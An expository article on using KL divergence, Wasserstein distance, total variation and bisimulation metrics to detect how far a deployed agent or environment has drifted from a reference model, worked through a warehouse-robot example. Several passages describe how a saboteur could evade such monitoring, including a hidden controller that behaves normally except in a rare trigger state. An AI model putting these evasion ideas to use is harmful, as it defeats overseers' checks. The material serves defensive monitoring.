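# Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein distances as measures of how far an environment or agent has moved from a reference model

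## The reference model, the deployed system and the two distances

Kullback-Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers who work on agents, meaning programs or robots that choose one action after another, use both to measure how far a deployed system has moved from the one its designers trained or tested. The earlier system supplies the reference model, which may be a model of the environment or a record of how the agent normally acts. The deployed system can move away from this reference by accident, such as when a wheel wears down or a floor gets wet, or because somebody has tampered with a sensor.

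Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the Kullback-Leibler distance in 1951 as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's notion of entropy. Wasserstein distance goes back to a 1781 memoir in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least work. Leonid Kantorovich put the problem into its modern form in the 1940s. It is important to know what each distance computes because the two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders.

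### Where a change can enter

An environment is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the rewards the agent collects at each step, and a transition kernel. The kernel gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent is represented by a policy, a possibly random rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty robotics and control tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term "nominal kernel" for the kernel that designers expect the agent to meet. The nominal kernel is a reference model against which one can compare the kernel the agent meets after deployment.

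As an example, a warehouse robot in a straight aisle is told to move one cell forward. The state is the robot's cell. In the reference model, the robot moves one cell with probability 0.8, fails to grip and stays where it is with probability 0.1, and overshoots to the second cell ahead with probability 0.1.

A change in the dynamics is a change in the kernel. Gu and colleagues build such changes into their tasks by altering the robot's body (for instance, lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5) or its surroundings, through wind or friction. Suppose dust on the warehouse floor makes the wheels slip, and the landing probabilities become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The robot now stays put three times as often when it issues the same command from the same cell.

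A change in the observations alters what the agent receives from its sensors but not the environment itself. Describing it requires a partially observable MDP, which adds a probability for each observation in each state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) distinguishes changes in the observations from changes in the dynamics by their consequences. A false observation affects the rest of a run only if it changes the action the agent picks at that step, whereas a change in the dynamics directly alters the next state and, with it, everything that follows.

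Even under that condition, false observations can reduce the agent's reward to zero. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes a toy environment with three states in which an adversary always shows the agent the wrong one. The policy that is optimal without the adversary then takes the wrong action at every step and earns nothing, although neither the kernel nor the policy has changed. A policy that chooses actions at random, with the same probabilities in every state, earns a discounted total of 50 with or without the adversary, because its behaviour does not depend on what it observes.

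The framework behind this example is the state-adversarial MDP. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) defines it by adding to the MDP a set B(s) for each true state s, containing the states that the adversary may present in its place. An ordinary partially observable MDP cannot express this because its observation probabilities are fixed, whereas here they depend on the adversary's policy. A distance compares two fixed distributions, but an adversary who changes tactics from hour to hour does not produce a fixed distribution, so a log can give at most an average over the period it covers.

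Finally, the policy can change, as when an operator retrains the agent, an update goes wrong or an intruder edits the controller. The two robustness frameworks above do not account for this, because they treat the policy as what is being trained. A policy change is easy to confuse with the other kinds of change. If the floor is clean but a faulty controller issues "wait" in place of "forward" a quarter of the time, the robot lands 0, 1 or 2 cells ahead with probabilities 0.325, 0.6 and 0.075. These probabilities are close to those the dust produces, even though the kernel has not changed.

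The borders are partly a matter of bookkeeping. If a motor fault corrupts the command after the policy has issued it, Gu and colleagues file the fault under a separate heading, disruption of actions. Schott and colleagues count it as a change in the dynamics, since the same command now has a different effect. False observations also allow a second description. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) represents the adversary as a rule ν that gives the probability ν(s̃ | s) of showing the agent s̃ when the true state is s. An onlooker who records true states and actions then sees the agent follow the policy

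π̃(a | s) = Σ ν(s̃ | s) π(a | s̃),

where the sum runs over the states s̃ that the adversary might show. To this onlooker the agent's behaviour has changed. To an engineer who reads the agent's own inputs and outputs, it has not.

A distance between distributions does not depend on whether an accident or an attack caused the change. Dust and a saboteur with a can of oil could produce the same kernel, and its distance from the reference model would be the same in both cases. But a saboteur can deliberately choose a change that barely affects the distance, which is one more reason to learn which changes each distance barely reflects.

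### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome, averaged under the first of them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For continuous outcomes, such as a position in centimetres, probability densities take the place of the probabilities and an integral takes the place of the sum. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, points out that this is a direct generalisation of the discrete case, which is not true of entropy.

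With the dusty floor as P and the reference as Q, the three terms are 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.330, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.173 and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0, so KL(deployed‖reference) is 0.157 nats. The total is never negative, even though single terms can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

One can read a nat as a unit of evidence. After each move, an observer could divide the probability of that landing under the deployed model by its probability under the reference model. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio when the deployed model is the true one. Gibbs and Su (2002) note in their review, *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, that the divergences of independent components add. Twenty independent moves on the dusty floor therefore give an average of 20 × 0.157 = 3.14 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 23 to 1 in favour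 of the deployed model.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number. KL(reference‖deployed) is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.120 nats. KL divergence is loosely called a distance, but it isn't one in the strict mathematical sense, because it is asymmetric and fails the triangle inequality.

The direction of the KL divergence determines what it penalises. KL(deployed‖reference) averages over what the robot does now, and it grows when the robot often does things that are rare under the reference. KL(reference‖deployed) averages over what the robot used to do, and it grows when the robot stops doing those things. If the robot stops overshooting, so that its landing probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, KL(deployed‖reference) is only 0.106 nats, but KL(reference‖deployed) is infinite. KL(deployed‖reference) is usually the natural choice for monitoring, since new behaviour is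 usually the worry. KL(reference‖deployed) responds more strongly when an agent has stopped doing something, such as pausing before a blind corner.

### When the divergence is infinite

In the next case, the floor is clean but the robot has a different fault. One move in a hundred, taken from those that used to land one cell ahead, ends 10 cells ahead. The reference model gives that outcome probability zero. By the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su set out, p ln(p/0) is infinite for any positive p, while 0 ln(0/q) is zero. KL(deployed‖reference) is therefore infinite. It would still be infinite if the fault occurred once in a billion moves, or if the robot landed 3 cells ahead rather than 10.

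A single landing at cell 10 refutes the reference model, however normally the system behaves afterwards. Infinity is therefore the right value for signalling that something impossible under the model has happened, but it is useless as a measure of how large the change is.

This is a practical problem because a zero in a reference model often marks an outcome that is possible but was not recorded. If the reference is a log of 1,000 moves, an outcome with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being missing from it. If it is missing and later occurs in service, the divergence between the two logs becomes infinite, even though the robot has not changed.

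A common fix is to give the missing outcome a small probability in the reference, but the divergence then depends on the probability chosen. If the 10-cell landing gets one chance in a thousand, taken from the one-cell outcome, KL(deployed‖reference) is 0.014 nats. For the same robot, one in a million gives 0.082 nats and one in a billion gives 0.151. Even the last figure is smaller than the 0.157 nats of the dusty floor, so whoever chooses this probability is in effect deciding how the two faults compare.

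Reversing the direction makes the divergence finite but discards most of the information. KL(reference‖deployed) is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.79), about 0.010 nats. The average is taken over the reference's outcomes, which don't include cell 10, so it reflects only the slight drop in the probability of one-cell moves.

### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance starts from Monge's sand. It is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. To make "move" precise, mathematicians use a coupling: a joint distribution γ(x, y) whose marginals, the distributions of x alone and of y alone, are P and Q. One can read it as a transport plan, in which γ(x, y) is the amount of probability that travels from x to y. Then

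W1(P, Q) = min Σ d(x, y) γ(x, y),

where the minimum is over all couplings. The function d is the ground metric, the distance between single outcomes, and for the robot the obvious choice is the number of cells.

Many plans connect the reference to the dusty floor. One draws the two landings independently of each other and moves probability by 0.52 cells on average. Another leaves in place everything that can stay and shifts 0.2 of probability from one cell ahead to zero cells ahead, which gives an average of 0.2 cells, the smallest possible. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) proves that, for outcomes on a line, W1 equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, the curves that give the probability of landing at or before each point. Between cells 0 and 1, the curve for dust is at 0.3 and the reference curve is at 0.1. They coincide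 from cell 1 on, so the area is 0.2. With the lurch, the curves differ by 0.01 from cell 1 to cell 10, so W1 is 0.09 cells, less than half the figure for dust.

There is a second definition, which the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem shows to be equal to the first:

W1(P, Q) = max { average of f under P − average of f under Q }.

Here the maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, meaning functions whose values at two outcomes never differ by more than the ground distance between them. If a plan moves probability by 0.2 cells on average, it cannot change the average of such a function by more than 0.2. Every plan therefore gives an upper bound on W1, and every such function gives a lower bound. The theorem states that the smallest upper bound equals the largest lower bound. For the dusty floor, f(x) = −x has an average of −0.8 in deployment and −1 in the reference. The difference of 0.2 equals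 the average distance the plan moves probability, so both the plan and the function are optimal.

In that example W1 equals the shift in the mean, but it can also be positive when the mean stays the same. A robot with landing probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 still moves one cell on average, yet its W1 from the reference is 0.4 cells. This is the change in the average of |x − 1|, the size of the miss. Chewi and colleagues note that W1 is at most ε exactly when no 1-Lipschitz function changes its average by more than ε. W1 is therefore convenient for limiting effects on average reward, as long as the reward does not vary too steeply from one outcome to the next.

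Someone has to choose the ground metric, which is often Euclidean distance but need not be, according to *The boundary method for semi-discrete optimal transport partitions and Wasserstein distance computation* (2017). If cells are half a metre long, the dust scores 0.1 metres and the lurch 0.045, but this only changes the unit. If instead cell 10 lies in a walkway where people work, and the designer sets the distance between the walkway and the robot's own lane at 100 cells, the lurch scores 0.01 × 100 = 1, five times the dust. KL divergence does not depend on the distances between cells, so it stays the same if they are relabelled, stretched or shuffled. Being able to choose the metric is an advantage where distances have a plain meaning, as on a warehouse floor, but a burden where they do not, as with camera images, which can differ in every pixel and still show the same aisle.

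Using W1 also means choosing p = 1 in the general p-Wasserstein distance, which raises each distance to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Under W2, the dust scores 0.45 cells and the lurch 0.81. This reverses their order under W1, because squaring the distances gives long moves more weight. W1 is the smallest distance in this family and gives the least weight to rare, distant outcomes.

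### Total variation and Pinsker's inequality

A third measure, the total variation distance, connects the other two. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For discrete outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences |P(x) − Q(x)|. On the dusty floor, the difference is largest for the event "the robot does not move", which has probability 0.3 in deployment and 0.1 in the reference, so the total variation is 0.2. For the lurch, the total variation is 0.01. The measure is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

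Total variation is the special case of W1 in which the ground metric is 1 between any two different outcomes. Like KL divergence, it is also an f-divergence, a type of measure that depends only on the probabilities and not on where the outcomes lie. W1 belongs to the integral probability metrics, which measure how much the average of a function can differ between two distributions, taking the largest difference over a chosen class of functions. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) cites earlier results that total variation is the only member of both families.

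Pinsker's inequality ties it to KL divergence. With KL in nats,

2 TV(P, Q)² ≤ KL(P‖Q), or equivalently TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

Since total variation is symmetric, the inequality holds for KL in either direction, and the smaller value gives the tighter bound. For the dusty floor, the two directions give upper limits of 0.28 and 0.25, against a true value of 0.2. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees that no event's probability has changed much. The bound gives no information once KL reaches 2 nats, because total variation cannot exceed 1. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence. The lurch, for example, has a total variation of 0.01 and an infinite KL divergence.

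On the other side, Gibbs and Su show that W1 lies between total variation times the smallest distance between two distinct outcomes and total variation times the largest. (The lower limit needs a finite set of outcomes.) For the dust that means between 0.2 and 0.4 cells, and for the lurch between 0.01 and 0.1. Combining the upper limit with Pinsker's inequality gives

W1(P, Q) ≤ D √(KL(P‖Q) / 2),

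where D is the largest distance. A small KL divergence therefore does limit W1, but only in proportion to how far the robot could possibly go. In a warehouse a hundred cells long, even 0.02 nats leaves room for a W1 of 10 cells.

### What each distance registers

| | Dust | Lurch |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | 0.2 of probability moves from 1 cell ahead to 0 | 0.01 of probability moves from 1 cell ahead to 10 |
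| KL(deployed‖reference) | 0.157 nats | infinite |
| KL(reference‖deployed) | 0.120 nats | 0.010 nats |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| W1 | 0.2 cells | 0.09 cells |

These figures take the probabilities as known. From a log one gets only estimates, with sampling error on top.

KL(deployed‖reference) is infinite for the lurch and finite for the dust, but by every other row the lurch is the smaller change. Both rankings are defensible, because the lurch proves the reference wrong but is rare. W1 also accounts for the length of the jump. The lurch involves a twentieth as much probability as the dust, yet its W1 is nearly half as large because each lurching move ends nine cells from where it should.

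Suppose the robot's stopping point is continuous, with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and a fault shifts the whole curve by 5 centimetres. W1 is 5 centimetres whatever the spread. KL divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, so it is 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 5 centimetres and 12.5 nats if it is 1 centimetre. KL divergence therefore measures the shift relative to the noise, which is what matters for telling the two systems apart.

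If the noise shrinks until the two distributions no longer overlap, KL no longer measures how far apart they are. In *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare two uniform distributions of equal width, one from the true environment and one from a learned model of it. Without overlap, KL is infinite and total variation is 1, however wide the gap. W1 is the distance between the midpoints, so it still falls as the learned model gets closer to the true environment. For this reason, they chose Wasserstein distance to train their model.

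W1 is not always the better behaved of the two distances. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives a pair of examples with opposite results. In one, an outcome at distance n has probability 1/n, and the remaining probability is at zero. As n grows, the total variation from a distribution that is always at zero approaches zero, while W1 stays at 1. For example, a robot that goes astray by a thousand cells once in a thousand moves has a W1 of one cell and a total variation of 0.001.

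The other example is a ripple. Positions that used to be spread evenly over an interval of length 1 now follow the density 1 + sin(2πnx), which bunches them into n narrow bands. The KL divergence of the rippled distribution from the even one is 0.307 nats and the total variation is 0.32, however fine the bands. W1 is 1/(2πn), because probability only has to move between a band and the gap next to it, and with a hundred bands it is 0.0016. An engineer who only wants to know where the robot will stop can ignore such a ripple, but probably should not ignore it when checking whether somebody has replaced the controller.

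## Choosing whether to compare transitions, actions, visited states or trajectories

The figures for the dust and the lurch describe where the robot lands after a single command. The robot receives thousands of commands in a working day, so an engineer has to decide which distributions to compare, and four choices are common.

Comparing transitions means comparing the kernels P(s′ | s, a) at each state-action pair. This requires logged triples of state, action and next state, with enough visits to each pair, but the log can come from any policy. Comparing actions means comparing the policies π(a | s) at each state. Logged state-action pairs are enough for this, or an engineer with access to the controller can read its probabilities without moving the robot. Comparing visited states, or visited state-action pairs, requires only an unordered collection of samples from each system. Comparing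 trajectories requires complete runs in their original order.

The choice sometimes depends on what data are available. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) study attackers who take partial control of one agent to make another fail. They point out that in many multi-agent systems each agent's actions are private, so an outside observer sees only the states.

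### The chain rule for KL divergence

For KL divergence, the trajectory level contains the policy and transition levels. Let π and P be the reference policy and kernel, and π̃ and P̃ the deployed ones. The reference gives the run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … the probability

ρ(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …,

where ρ is the distribution of the starting state. The deployed system gives it the same product with tildes. The logarithm turns the ratio of the two products into a sum of log-ratios, one for each factor. For a fixed state at step t, the average of the policy log-ratio over the deployed agent's actions is the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. For a fixed state and action, the average of the transition log-ratio is the KL divergence between the two kernels. Averaging over the states and actions that the deployed system reaches at step t, and adding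 up the steps, gives the chain rule:

KL(trajectories) = KL(ρ̃‖ρ) + Σₜ E[KL(π̃(· | sₜ)‖π(· | sₜ))] + Σₜ E[KL(P̃(· | sₜ, aₜ)‖P(· | sₜ, aₜ))].

The averages E run over the deployed system's visits. For KL(reference‖deployed) they would run over the reference's.

The chain rule, unlike the rule for adding up independent moves, allows each step to depend on the one before. If the policy has a memory, the whole history replaces the state. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this version of the rule to language models, where the history is the prompt plus every token (word fragment) so far. *TeamTR* (2026) applies it to agents that send each other messages, where the KL divergence between two message distributions is the expected sum of the divergences between their token distributions.

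Trajectory KL weights a change in the environment by how often the robot encounters it. Suppose the robot starts from the same cell as in the reference and receives the command "forward" 50 times on the dusty floor. Each step adds 0.157 nats, so the trajectory KL is 7.85 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2,600 to 1. If only five of the 50 commands on the same floor are "forward", and the dust does not affect the others, the total is 0.785 nats, or about 2 to 1.

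### When terms cancel

If only the policy has changed, P̃ equals P, every transition log-ratio is ln 1 = 0, and only the policy terms remain. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this case. One can therefore compare two controllers over whole runs without knowing the kernel, as long as one can sample the states they visit. If only the environment has changed, the policy terms cancel. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) gives the simplest version, for a Markov chain that starts from its long-run distribution. The KL divergence between paths of n steps is then the divergence between the starting distributions plus n times the average transition KL.

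When both the policy and the transitions have changed, the chain rule separates their contributions to the divergence. If the reference policy issues "forward" with probability 0.9 and "wait" with probability 0.1, and a faulty controller changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, the policy term is 0.092 nats per step. On the dusty floor, the transition term is 0.75 × 0.157, or 0.118 nats per step, so the two terms total 10.5 nats over 50 steps. With the old controller, the transition term would have been 0.141 nats per step. The faulty controller makes the change in the floor look smaller because the robot drives forward less often.

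Leaving a variable out of the log can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the divergence between full trajectories into the divergence between executed actions plus nonnegative terms for the variables that a record of actions omits. With the faulty controller on a clean floor, the divergence is 0.092 nats per step if the log includes commands and landings, but 0.051 if it includes only landings. In the second log, a robot that waited looks the same as one that failed to grip.

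The total also depends on the length of the time step. If a controller picks actions twice as often, with the same probabilities, the policy terms double, so trajectory KL figures from controllers that run at different rates are not comparable. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (Linzner and Koeppl, 2019) shows that in continuous time the divergence between two MDPs with different policies is infinite, and therefore compares models that share a policy.

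### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure records how often, on average, a policy visits each state-action pair in a given environment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the discounted form:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ < 1 gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to 1. For runs of fixed length, one can instead use the undiscounted fraction of steps at which each pair occurs. The expected reward, weighted the same way, is the sum over all pairs of μ(s, a) times the reward for that pair. Two systems with the same occupancy measure μ therefore have the same expected reward under any reward that depends only on states and actions.

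Not every table of frequencies is possible, since the robot can't spend time in a cell without first getting there. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, state this condition as a balance between the probability that flows into a state and the time spent there. Any table that satisfies it corresponds to a policy, π(a | s) = μ(s, a)/μ(s), where μ(s) is the total for state s. Conversely, any policy that doesn't vary with time has exactly one occupancy measure. In a fixed environment, the policy and its occupancy measure can therefore be computed from each other for the states the agent visits, but two policies can be very close while their occupancy measures are far apart.

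Suppose the robot drives around a lane and at each step may turn off into a charging bay, where it stays for the rest of a 1,000-step shift. The reference policy turns off with probability 0.001 per step and the deployed policy with probability 0.01. At any step in the lane, the total variation distance between the two policies is 0.009 and KL(deployed‖reference) is 0.014 nats, less than a tenth of the figure for the dust. On average, the reference robot spends 63% of its shift in the lane and the deployed robot 10%. The total variation distance between their distributions of visited states is therefore 0.53, about sixty times the distance between the policies. Averaging the policy KL over the deployed robot's whole shift gives an even smaller figure, 0.0014 nats per step, because the robot spends most of the shift in the bay, where the policies are identical.

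Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar trap in a proof. One policy leaves a state with probability 1 − γ per step and the other with probability 2(1 − γ), and neither can return to it. As γ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities vanishes, but the share of discounted time spent past the exit is about a half under the first policy and two thirds under the second. In their more realistic simulation of an insulin controller, slightly smaller doses at each step take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. But a large occupancy distance does not by itself mean harm. In gridworld tests in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a penalty on this distance often could not separate exploits from real improvements.

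Visited states can drift only slowly if the policy changes little at each step. Li and colleagues show that after t steps the total variation distance between the histories is at most tε and at most √(tδ/2), where ε and δ are the largest total variation distance and KL divergence between the policies at any single step. For the charging bay these limits are 0.90 and 0.84 after 100 steps, while the true difference in the robot's location is 0.54. Liu and colleagues prove a discounted version, in which the distance between visited states is at most γε/(1 − γ). An attacker can therefore keep the agent's whereabouts looking normal by keeping ε small, although the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an early shift in a language model's policy affects more of the remaining text than a late one, whereas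 the chain rule gives both the same weight.

A change in the environment can also shift the occupancy measure, even if the policy stays the same. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) model deployment as such a change and measure it by the W1 distance between the old and new transition kernels. An occupancy distance alone therefore can't show whether the environment or the policy changed. It also ignores order, so a robot that alternates between two cells scores the same as one that spends the first half of its shift in one cell and the second half in the other.

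When text is generated token by token, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues can prove that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the policy KLs. The proof fails if an agent uses tools with unpredictable results or if several routes lead to the same state. Outside special cases like this one, the occupancy KL has no convenient formula, and Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to tell the two systems' state-action pairs apart.

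### Average or worst case

The chain rule weights each state by how often the deployed system visits it. One can instead take the largest distance over all states, or over all state-action pairs when comparing kernels. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes a training method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Its theory requires a limit on the KL divergence in every state. Enforcing that many constraints is impractical, so the method limits the average over visited states. The two limits performed about equally well in the paper's experiments. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later gave some theoretical support for this substitution by bounding the difference in performance using the average divergence instead of the maximum.

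But the average can be small even when the worst case is large. Li and colleagues prove this with two policies that differ by 1 nat in a single context and agree everywhere else. If the context arises with probability p, the KL divergence between whole sequences is p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1. In the warehouse, dust might cover just one cell, where the robot receives one "forward" command in every thousand steps. The average is then 0.00016 nats per step and the worst case is 0.157. The worst case is more useful if that cell is at the top of a staircase.

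The maximum requires an estimate for every pair, and a pair with only three visits gives a very noisy one, so the largest value in the table may only reflect chance. Guarantees based on the maximum also tend to be loose over long runs. Li and colleagues bound the error from predicting a new policy's reward, which lies between 0 and 1, with samples from an old policy. For 4,096 tokens and a worst-case divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound is 1,677. Their own best bound is 8.2, which is much smaller but still too large to be informative for a reward in that range. It seems sensible to report the average together with the largest value among pairs that have enough visits, and to list the pairs that have too few.

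### States the agent never visits

The chain rule for trajectory KL multiplies a state's term by zero if the deployed system never reaches that state. If somebody oils a ramp that the robot's current orders never send it up, the transition kernel on the ramp may change by several nats, but the trajectory KL is exactly zero. The trajectory distributions are identical, and so are the occupancy measures, so any other distance between them is also zero and collecting more data under the same orders does not help. An intruder can exploit this by installing a controller that copies the reference policy in every state except one that normal work never produces, such as a particular pattern of lights on a wall.

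The reverse divergence, KL(reference‖deployed), averages over the reference robot's visits, so it counts the ramp if that robot used to drive there. But computing it requires the deployed kernel on the ramp, and the deployed robot's log has no data from there.

It helps to choose the states deliberately. An engineer can feed recorded or invented states to a robot's controller while the robot stands still, and an auditor of a language-model agent can run the same text through the agent's model and the reference model and compare their token probabilities. A changed transition kernel is harder to test because the robot has to act in the environment, for example by going up a ramp. Either way, the comparison covers only the states the tester chose.

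### Wasserstein distance between trajectories

Computing W1 between trajectories requires a ground metric on whole sequences, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. On the dusty floor, the robot falls a further 0.2 cells behind the reference, on average, with each "forward" command. After 50 commands, W1 is 10 cells if the metric compares only final positions, and 255 cells if it adds up the gaps after every command. A metric of 0 for identical sequences and 1 for all others again gives total variation. A robot that drives the right route one step late is about one cell off at every step, but a metric that lets sequences shift in time would assign almost no distance to the delay.

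No chain rule as simple as that for KL divergence connects these figures to the distances at single steps. Even after one step, the W1 between positions can be smaller than the average W1 between the kernels, because movements out of different cells can offset each other. *Propagation of Chaos for Nonlinear Markov Chains* (2026) proves that it is never larger. Over several steps, the environment may shrink or amplify earlier errors. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a fixed sequence of n actions

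W1(positions after n steps) ≤ Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Here Δ is the largest W1 between the two kernels for any state and action. K bounds the factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two starting points, and the smaller of the two systems' values is enough. With Δ = 0.2 cells and 50 steps, K = 1 gives a limit of 10 cells, which the dusty floor example reaches exactly. If floor markers pull the robot back towards its planned position, so that K = 0.9, the limit is 2 cells. If small errors grow, so that K = 1.1, the limit is 233 cells.

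A second obstacle is that an ordinary transport plan can use the later steps of a run to decide how to match the earlier ones. *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (Blanchet, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-step process, adapted here to the robot. In the reference, the robot stops at the centre of a junction and then moves one metre left or right with equal probability. In deployment, it stops a centimetre left of centre before going left and a centimetre right of centre before going right. A plan can pair runs that turn the same way, so W1 is one centimetre. But an observer can predict the deployed robot's turn from where it stops, which is impossible in the reference.

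The adapted Wasserstein distance accounts for this by allowing only plans that match the two runs step by step, without using the future of either. At the junction, such a plan can't depend on which way the reference robot will turn, so half the pairs end up two metres apart and the distance is 1.01 metres. KL divergence needs no such correction, because every term in its chain rule is already conditional on the past. The two Wasserstein distances differ less when the next step depends smoothly on earlier ones. Blanchet and colleagues show that the adapted W1 is then at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary W1. Bisimulation metrics instead build future transitions into the distance between states.

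### Which level to use

| Question | What to compare | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Has the floor, the motor or another part of the environment changed? | Transitions for the same state and action | KL for evidence of a change, W1 for its size in cells |
| Has somebody altered the controller? | Actions, given the inputs the agent received | Policy KL in logged and deliberately chosen states |
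| Does the robot spend its time in different places? | Occupancy measures | Total variation or W1 |
| How strongly does a log point to a change of any kind? | Trajectories | Trajectory KL, split by the chain rule |
| Has the order or timing of events changed? | Trajectories | Trajectory KL or adapted Wasserstein distance |
| Is there a serious change in a rare situation? | Transitions or actions, one state at a time | The largest KL or W1, with tests in states the log lacks |

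## Comparing whole decision processes with optimal transport

Comparing transitions, actions or visited states requires matching each state in the reference model with the same state in the deployed system, which is impossible if the two have different states. Suppose the reference is a simulator that divides the aisle into one-metre cells, but the robot's new scanner reports half-metre cells. The two models then share no states, so the KL divergence between their next-state distributions is always infinite and the total variation distance is always 1, even if the robot drives exactly as before.

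Comparing one state at a time also leaves out the later consequences of a change. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it works. In the reference model, a working robot is still working at the next step with probability 0.9, and otherwise it gets stranded permanently and earns nothing. On the dusty floor, the probability that it keeps working falls to 0.8. At the working state, the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is 0.1, and KL(deployed‖reference) is 0.044 nats. Neither figure depends on how much reward a stranded robot loses or on whether somebody soon frees it.

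### The bisimulation metric

Bisimulation began as a way to decide whether two computer processes behave identically. In an MDP, two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and lead to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. The states can have different names and can even belong to different models. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) uses a small example to show how sensitive this definition is to small differences. Two states each lead to a third, which gives a reward slightly above zero. If the two probabilities of getting there differ at all, the first two states are not bisimilar. Probabilities estimated from a log almost never agree exactly, so this test would nearly always find a difference.

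Their remedy is the bisimulation metric, which is zero for bisimilar states and grows gradually as rewards and probabilities move apart. For a state s in the reference and a state s′ in the deployed system, it is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { (1 − γ) |r(s, a) − r̃(s′, a)| + γ W1(P(· | s, a), P̃(· | s′, a); d) }.

Here r and r̃ are the two reward functions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The d after the semicolon is the ground metric for the transport between next states. It appears on both sides of the equation because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their possible next states. A solution is called a fixed point because putting it into the right-hand side gives it back unchanged, and for γ < 1 there is only one. Ferns and colleagues defined the metric for states of a single MDP, but it can also compare two models if we treat them as separate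 parts of one MDP.

The rewards and transition probabilities determine how far apart two states are, so the designer does not have to choose a ground metric.

### Computing the distance for the stranded robot

One computes the metric by setting every distance to zero and then repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. The first pass measures only differences in reward. With γ = 0.9, a working robot and a stranded one are then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 apart, and the two working states are still at distance zero.

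The second pass uses these distances as the ground metric. The best plan for matching the probability leaving the two working states pairs 0.8 from working to working and 0.1 from stranded to stranded. The remaining 0.1 has to pair a working reference robot with a stranded deployed one, which are 0.1 apart under this metric. The distance between the working states is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Later passes account for consequences further in the future.

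| Passes | Working (reference) to stranded (deployed) | Working (reference) to working (deployed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.519 | 0.162 |
| Limit | 0.526 | 0.169 |

In this small example, we can also solve for the limit directly. The distance x from working to stranded satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9x, which gives 0.526. The distance y between the working states satisfies y = 0.9 × (0.8y + 0.1 × 0.526), which gives 0.169. In larger models, we have to stop after a finite number of passes. Ferns and colleagues prove that the error after n passes is at most γⁿ, so 44 passes guarantee an error of at most 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and 459 passes guarantee the same when γ = 0.99.

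### What the distance limits

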